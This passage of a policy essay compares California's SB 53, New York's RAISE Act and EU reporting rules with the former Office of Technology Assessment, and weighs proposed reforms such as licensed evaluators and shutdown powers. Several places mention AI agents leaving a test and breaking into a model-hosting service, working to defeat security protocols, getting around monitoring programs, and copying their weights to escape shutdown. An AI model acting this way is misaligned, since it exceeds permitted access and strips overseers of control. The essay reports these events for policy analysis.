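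In the text that AGORA reproduces, officials can inform the legislature in two ways. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may forward an individual incident report or employee report, after they "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The legislature has no matching right to demand one. The state must also produce three yearly reports:

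| Yearly report | Who writes it | Subject | First due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents it has reviewed, anonymised and aggregated | 1 January 2027 |
| Employee warnings | Attorney general | Employees' reports it has reviewed, anonymised and aggregated | 1 January 2027 |
| Definitions | Department of Technology | Whether to change who and what the Act covers | 1 January 2027 |

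The forwarding power and the yearly reports do not cover the internal-use summaries. Suppose that in early 2027 five large developers each tell the Office of Emergency Services that they can no longer reliably monitor their newest unreleased models. The office's staff might be the only people in the state who could see that the whole industry had the same problem. The incident report would leave it out because no incident had happened. The Act limits access to the summaries, but it does not expressly forbid the office to describe the pattern to a committee without naming anyone, nor does it require the office to do so.

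None of the three yearly reports seems to have appeared by December 2026, and none is late. The state's register of reports to the legislature lists the first, the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, with due dates up to 2038. In August 2026, the register showed no filing for it. Under the Act, the reports go to the legislature, and two also go to the governor, but the Act has no provision on publication. The register has a field for a web link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read them.

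The first incident report may contain little information. The incident form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Lawmakers also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, and the office considers that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. The office must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's, and it counts only the incidents it has reviewed. Later reports may contain more, because in September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the list, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

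Anonymity also limits what legislators can do with the report. CalMatters (2025) expected it to give some information about how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but not to identify the models responsible. With so few large developers, the office will have to choose between detail and anonymity. If it wrote that one company's agents had left a test and broken into a service that hosts AI models, readers would know it meant OpenAI. If it wrote only that one loss-of-control incident had occurred, a committee would not know which company to question.

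The attorney general's report has a similar problem and draws on a narrower source. Amendments removed contractors from the Act's protections, and covered employees may warn a federal authority or their own company instead, so the attorney general might never hear of their concerns. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have had the attorney general publish a single summary of incidents and employee warnings. Legislators will now have to compare two anonymised documents to see whether employees warned about the same events that companies reported, and the documents may not contain enough detail for that.

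The Department of Technology's report comes closest to the OTA's work. The department must assess "recent evidence and developments" and consider the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government. But it may advise the legislature only on the Act's definitions. The Act steers that advice towards practical questions, such as whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could check this. The department could describe strong evidence of a new danger, but its formal recommendation would still be about thresholds of computing power and revenue.

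California's legislators learned most of what they know about the events of 2026 from sources other than the reports. They heard from the Office of Emergency Services at a hearing in August. In October Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. On 18 November the state published recommendations for a much stronger law, and legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. The first yearly reports are due more than three weeks after that.

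This order of events is awkward for the theory behind SB 53. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence first. But the state proposed changes in response to a series of public hacking incidents, before the Act's reporting system had produced a single public finding. The agency that wrote the recommendations did consult the Office of Emergency Services, so the confidential filings may have influenced them, but the governor's announcement doesn't indicate whether they did.

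### New York's office

New York's office, DIGIT, will not receive its first summaries of internal-use risks until spring 2027. Governor Hochul announced when she signed the RAISE Act that the office would report annually, but it has had nothing to report on yet.

The New York office can write rules, which gives it more room than its Californian counterpart to improve the information it receives. Its partner, the research centre at Binghamton University, could study a question across companies, such as how often agents get around the programs that monitor them, and publish a general answer. It is not clear whether the office will share confidential summaries with the centre. Without them, the centre would work from the same frameworks and system cards as any other outside reader.

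### What reaches the EU's institutions

The AI Office receives the most useful information for understanding the industry as a whole, through signatories' forecasts of when they will reach higher risk tiers (Measure 1.1 of the Code) and their notes on developments that matter beyond one model (Measure 7.5).

Pooled forecasts could work as an early warning. Suppose the hospital company expects to reach its tier 3, a model that can take over an electricity operator's network, in late 2027, and two rivals expect comparable models in mid-2027 and early 2029. (The dates are invented.) The government would learn little from any one forecast, but the three together suggest that grid operators have less than a year to prepare. The AI Office would first have to convert the companies' tiers to a common scale, since a rival's "tier 3" may describe a much weaker model. It would also lack forecasts from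 developers that have not signed the Code.

The Code does not require the AI Office to combine the forecasts or pass them on, and the office has apparently not published a combined summary.

The Scientific Panel's alerts to the AI Office must concern a particular model, which the panel suspects of posing a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or of belonging in the systemic-risk category. They are therefore better suited to flagging a dangerous release than a gradual trend, such as models in general becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether the panel has issued any alerts. Uuk's account of two November meetings that the panel's leaders attended does not mention one.

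Those meetings are the clearest case so far of officials sharing an industry-wide picture. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum, which represents companies, civil society and other interested groups, on its enforcement work and presented a stocktaking of technological developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later the member states' AI Board heard a separate technological stocktaking. These presentations resemble a small technology assessment, but only their topics are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office drew on confidential Model Reports or on published research.

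Member states vote on EU laws through the Council, so the Board's briefing may reach people who legislate. The European Parliament has an equal say on most laws but no vote on either body. The Commission must report to the Parliament and the Council on how the AI Act is working, but such a report is different from a study of the technology.

### Four comparisons with an OTA study

The table compares these sources with an OTA study. It also includes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which led to SB 53, because it is closer to the OTA's work than anything the laws require.

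| | Who chooses the question | Benefits and policy options | Are the findings public? | Who does the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA study | Congressional committees, the office's board or its director | Both, usually without a recommendation | Yes, once the board released them | The office's staff, with an outside panel |
| California's yearly reports | The statute | No benefits; advice on three definitions only | Probably, but anonymised | State officials, mostly from others' accounts |
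| AI Office briefings | The AI Office | Not known | Only the topics | AI Office staff |
| California report of 2025 | The governor | Both, as general principles | Yes | Academics and policy researchers |

The first column may matter most. A committee chair could ask the OTA how a technology would affect hospitals over ten years and what Congress might do about it. Under SB 53, a California legislator can't put such a question to the Office of Emergency Services and expect a study in return. The office will instead report how many incidents of a certain kind occurred. The EU's Advisory Forum has somewhat more freedom. In November its members discussed making AI companions or AI agents a subject of their own advice, and a study of companions could cover the emotional dependence that the state laws leave out.

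The three academic and policy leaders whom Newsom asked for the 2025 report circulated a draft that March, collected feedback through a form, and described their changes in the final version. Frontier model laws have no equivalent draft-and-comment stage. Bommasani and colleagues discussed benefits as well as risks and took no position on any bill, much as the OTA would have. They left out effects on work and the environmental effects of data centres. The legislature cited the report in SB 53's findings, which is good evidence that such a study can shape a law.

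But it was a single study, and the governor asked for it, not the legislature. The same is true of the recommendations of November 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Government Operations Agency prepared them in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The agency finished in about two months, far faster than the OTA's critics were used to, but it argued for particular measures, whereas the OTA set out options. A future governor with less interest in AI could stop commissioning such work.

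Analysts' independence is also harder to secure than the last column suggests. In AI, the most knowledgeable people often move between the companies and their observers. *Trust but Verify* notes that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report, now works at Anthropic, and that one of its own advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Both moved after finishing their work on the Carnegie report, and such moves don't prove bias. People also move the other way. Another contributor to the report, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which will need people who can read what developers send it.

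### The International AI Safety Report and the Government Accountability Office

Two institutions already do part of the OTA's work on AI. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a large group of independent experts writes it. A second edition appeared in February 2026. The report reviews what general-purpose AI can do, its risks, and methods for managing them. It describes disagreements among experts but doesn't recommend policies.

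It resembles an OTA study in breadth and openness, and policymakers use it. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, took their definition of artificial general intelligence from it. But it concentrates on risks and serves dozens of governments at once, so California's legislators cannot learn from it what would follow if they amended SB 53. It relies mainly on published evidence, so it does not draw on incident reports, internal-use summaries or Model Reports. The 2026 edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Because the survey appears roughly once a year, it can explain such events only afterwards.

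The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which takes requests from congressional committees and publishes most of its findings, issued a technology assessment of generative AI's environmental and human effects in April 2025. One of its policy options was to maintain current efforts, which resembles NEPA's no-action alternative. The assessment also found that companies generally do not report details of the energy and water their models use. The state laws would not have helped the GAO get these details, because electricity use falls outside catastrophic risk.

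Members of Congress who want to know about catastrophic risk face a different obstacle, because no federal law now requires developers to file risk assessments, and California's and New York's filings go to state offices. The GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, so a committee could in principle ask it to review CAISI's tests of unreleased models, though the most sensitive results might stay classified. For everything else, GAO analysts would have to rely on system cards, interviews and any records the companies chose to share.

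## Proposals to complete the assessments, and the case against

In the autumn of 2026, officials, lawmakers and advocates proposed ways to fill the gaps in these laws. Most of their proposals would give outsiders more power to judge a developer's assessment and act on it. Few would widen the range of harms a developer must study, and none of the main ones would clearly require it to compare releasing a model with delaying it or not releasing it. Critics of fuller assessments mostly object to their breadth and the delays they would cause, so their arguments apply much more to some of these proposals than to others.

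### California's recommendations

On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The recitals of *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mention apparent attempts by individuals to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. CalMatters pointed out that some of the measures he asked about came from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. It has no legal force unless the legislature acts on it.

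The agency recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, instead of leaving them to each company. Nothing in California law currently "sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release" (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In the running example, the hospital company and its rival set their own margins, so only one of them needed a filter. The state might instead require a filter for any model that takes over more than 30 percent (an invented figure) of a standard set of simulated networks. Both companies would then need a filter, and readers could compare their scores.

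State-licensed evaluators would check compliance. They would turn the standards into testing procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. The Governor of California describes testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, so officials could see evidence well before release. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke an evaluator's licence and might assign evaluators to companies itself, which would prevent a company from replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

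The company would also have to prove that it complies. If it could not, a court could bar any further model development until it did, according to Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, supports the plan. On his account, this would bind the company more tightly than NEPA's purely procedural duties.

The agency proposes an emergency power to shut down a model. Each developer would need a tested shutdown plan, and its testers would have to look for ways the plan could fail, such as a model copying its weights elsewhere. If a developer refused to act, officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and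 lift the order once the danger had passed.

That last condition comes closest to an analysis of alternatives. Before shutting down the hospital company's model, officials would have to ask whether a stricter filter, or cutting off customers the company has not vetted, would be enough. But they would ask this only after the danger had appeared, long after the choice between a full and a staged release had been made.

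Two further recommendations would give the state better information. Under the first, developers would report any loss of control over a model, whether or not it injured anyone, and the deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Such a rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Under the second, developers would report each quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that AI systems use for AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The cap is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without people.

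The agency did not address one gap. According to CalMatters, its report covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or children's mental health. The report's co-authors argue that once licensed auditors have learned to test for catastrophes, they will find it easier to test for other harms. That may be true of biased rankings, which auditors can measure by testing the model. It is less convincing for job losses, which depend on what thousands of employers decide to do.

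### The Carnegie report, the European letter and the bills in Congress

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published a week before the governor's announcement, calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and is mainly about making it work as written. It examines how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. More detail would improve the frameworks without a new statute, because readers can check precise promises. The paper also calls for California to strengthen the system of outside evaluation and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

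In Europe the rules already exist, and the November open letter to the European Council calls for enforcing them. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote it, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step the law allows, from its own evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter also asks for the AI Office to have the capacity to verify developers' claims. The office could then rerun the hospital company's simulated attacks and compare its score with the one in the Model Report. These measures would add an outside check on evidence the EU already receives, without changing what developers must study.

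Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, counts several bipartisan proposals in Congress for independent audits, incident reports, pre-deployment evaluations or ways to suspend dangerous systems, none of them yet law. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. As introduced, it would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced models, and a developer that deployed one without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires developers to take part but sets no standard that a model must meet, so a company could still release a model after a bad result, much as an agency can proceed with a project under NEPA despite bad findings. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, based on the test results. This would partly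 revive the OTA's function, though only for one class of risks and with the recommendation of permanent oversight decided in advance.

A California ballot initiative covers the widest range of harms of the proposals here. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), it would create a commission to review companies' plans for protecting against safety risks, loss of human control and workforce displacement. Each year the commission would issue, change or revoke a company's certification, judging its plans by best practices that companies had already demonstrated. Companies would also have to notify the commission before expanding capabilities, and it could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. This is the only proposal here that would have developers' documents cover job losses.

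### Dean Ball's objection to listing uses in advance

Dean Ball, the Carnegie adviser now at OpenAI, made the best-known case against impact assessments for general-purpose models. He made it in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, written soon after the 2024 presidential election. He accepts that such assessments can make sense for narrow systems. A bank that builds a program to predict whether applicants will repay their loans knows what decision the program makes and what data it uses. The project is already slow and expensive, so a check for discrimination adds little to the cost.

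Ball's counterexample is a dentist who tries a new general model on some paperwork. Within a minute the model has filled in the forms, written scripts to automate the office and, unasked, built a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11 to 14 percent. Different prices might affect a protected group of patients, so under a law like Colorado's SB 205 the dentist would have to write an impact assessment. The assessment would begin with the system's purpose and intended uses, which the dentist doesn't know yet. Ball calls this a Catch-22, because the dentist needs experience with the model to write the document and needs the document to get that experience.

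He expects businesses to respond by centralising decisions about AI, sticking to approved plans that no longer make sense, and watching their employees more closely. He also expects fewer businesses to adopt the technology, so the public would lose much of its benefit. One reader commented on the essay that it would be irresponsible to rebuild a practice around a system nobody there understands, and that having no required checks also seems bad.

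Ball aimed the argument at discrimination laws that reach ordinary businesses, and he set bills like SB 1047 aside at the start. But it also applies to developers wherever a proposal would make them study broad social effects. If the hospital company had to assess how its assistant would affect office work, it would have to guess which employers would buy the assistant, which tasks they would hand over, and whether they would then dismiss anyone. Ball's objection therefore applies most strongly to the ballot initiative's displacement plans, since a long section of guesses would not help anyone decide about the release. A public body could study the same question better after some months of use, with data from many companies. The OTA worked roughly this way, and it did not need a complete list of uses either.

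The objection has little force against assessments of catastrophic risk, because analysts can start from the harm. They can ask what an attacker would need to shut down a region's hospitals, then test whether the model supplies it, without predicting how other users, such as dentists, will use the model. The objection doesn't count against outside verification either, since an evaluator needs only the model and the test to repeat fifty simulated attacks.

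Ball's example arguably supports comparing alternatives, contrary to his conclusion. If nobody can know a general model's uses before people try it, a developer has a reason to compare a full release with a limited one, because a limited release would reveal those uses at lower risk. Ball does not draw this inference and instead proposes exempting foundation models from such laws altogether.

### Delay and defensive paperwork

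Opponents of broader duties often cite NEPA as a warning. The Council on Environmental Quality studied 1,276 environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018. The time from the notice of intent to the record of decision averaged 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5. A quarter took more than six years. In a companion study, the council found that final statements averaged 661 pages. Agencies write much of that text to protect themselves in lawsuits. In *Seven County*, Justice Kavanaugh complained that a "legislative acorn" had grown into a "judicial oak" that hindered infrastructure.

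Part of this delay has other causes, because the measured time includes periods when a sponsor is looking for money, changing the design or waiting for another permit. Full statements are also rare, making up less than 1 percent of NEPA reviews according to an estimate that the Government Accountability Office reported in 2014. The 4.5-year average predates the deadlines that Congress set in 2023.

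Even so, a procedure that slow would be useless for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, and at that pace a dozen models would come out during a review of median length. The current statutory limit of two years would still be far too long.

The complaint about NEPA applies to a proposal to the extent that the proposal copies the features of NEPA that caused it, which are mostly public drafts, rounds of comments, consultation among many agencies and the threat of suits by opponents. The California recommendations, as the governor and others have summarised them, include no public draft and no new right for residents to sue, and the court cases they provide for are mostly between the state and a developer. The complaint would apply more strongly to a duty to study all of a model's social effects. Critics could call the study of each added effect inadequate,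 and a developer would probably respond as highway agencies have, by writing more.

A short comparison of release options would take much less time. The hospital company already had most of the numbers for its four options, because it had tested the model with and without the filter. The comparison would be slow only if outsiders could keep demanding that the company add options, as NEPA litigants once did. Lawmakers could prevent this by naming the options in the statute, such as full release, staged access, a fixed delay and no release.

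Outside verification has its own risk of delay. Wiblin, who wants the California plan to pass, concedes that there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. If a court could halt development until a company had demonstrated compliance, a shortage of evaluators could also halt work on a safe model. Evaluators would cause less delay if they worked alongside the company from the start of training instead of arriving at the end, but the state would still have to find them. SB 813 requires the state to publish its criteria for designating verification organisations by 1 May 2027.

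The burden of proof could also produce defensive paperwork. A company that must show a court it complied will keep and file everything, and its lawyers will write the summaries. A state standard that requires a few comparable test results would limit the paperwork better than one that requires a full justification.

Delaying a release is a loss only if the release would have done more good than harm in the meantime. The hospital company's three-month delay, for instance, would give software makers time to repair known flaws. It is fair to object to a delay that gives nobody information or time to prepare.

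### Transparency as the starting point

Other critics support SB 53 but think lawmakers should go no further for now. In *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 American Enterprise Institute report, John Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point. The evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify* is also a reason to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, and California's system has barely started to supply that evidence. Tam also notes that the likelihood and timing of the most serious risks remain uncertain.

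This argument is strongest against fixed technical standards. If California had written a hacking threshold into law in 2024, it would probably have been obsolete by the summer of 2026. The state could reduce the problem by legislating only the aim, such as a minimum resistance to known ways around a filter, and letting licensed evaluators update the tests. It would then have to check that the evaluators didn't weaken them.

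The argument is weak against outside verification, because verification is itself a way of gathering evidence. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes the expert report behind SB 53 as saying that "transparency alone is insufficient". The experts pointed to tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even though the evidence was available. ARI adds that without a robust requirement for third-party checks, the state might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex somewhat supports this, because no neutral tester had the job of settling it.

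Supporters of transparency have even less reason to oppose requiring a comparison of alternatives. A rule requiring developers to disclose which options they considered, and the risk they expected from each, would leave them free to choose any of them. Like SB 53's four summaries, this would be a transparency duty. It would also let lawmakers see, over several years, how often companies pass over a safer option and what reasons they give.

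### Federal pressure on the state laws

Whatever California adopts must survive opposition from the federal government, which prefers voluntary commitments such as the September accord. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses lists California's laws among its targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 remains in force.

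Congress could override the states, but it probably won't do so soon. Wiblin says he heard in Washington that pre-emption is "basically off the table" before the new Congress meets, and he doubts that the next one would replace California's rules with much weaker ones. According to Uuk, Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The Hawley–Blumenthal proposal, like any other bill, will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in the House, has promised to introduce an AI safety bill once he takes office.

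Wiblin sees lawsuits as the bigger threat. He expects developers to claim that California is restricting their speech, regulating beyond its borders, or shutting down models without due process. The proposed right to seek an injunction against a shutdown order would help with the last claim. The speech claim matters more for what goes into an assessment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A duty to give an opinion on whether a model will cause discrimination or unemployment looks more like that law than a duty to hand over test scores, which are facts about a product. Lawmakers who want developers to study such effects therefore face a legal difficulty as well as Ball's practical one. They would avoid much of both by giving the work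 to a public body.

The legislature returned on 7 December. KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that, according to Newsom, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he planned another order so agencies could start preparing before the bills passed. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him in January, has endorsed state standards, independent verification, fuller incident reports and the shutdown power. Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI research by AI systems.

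Unless lawmakers speed it up, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. They could make it an urgency measure, which takes effect the day the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each, though some of them might not vote for the strongest provisions. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.
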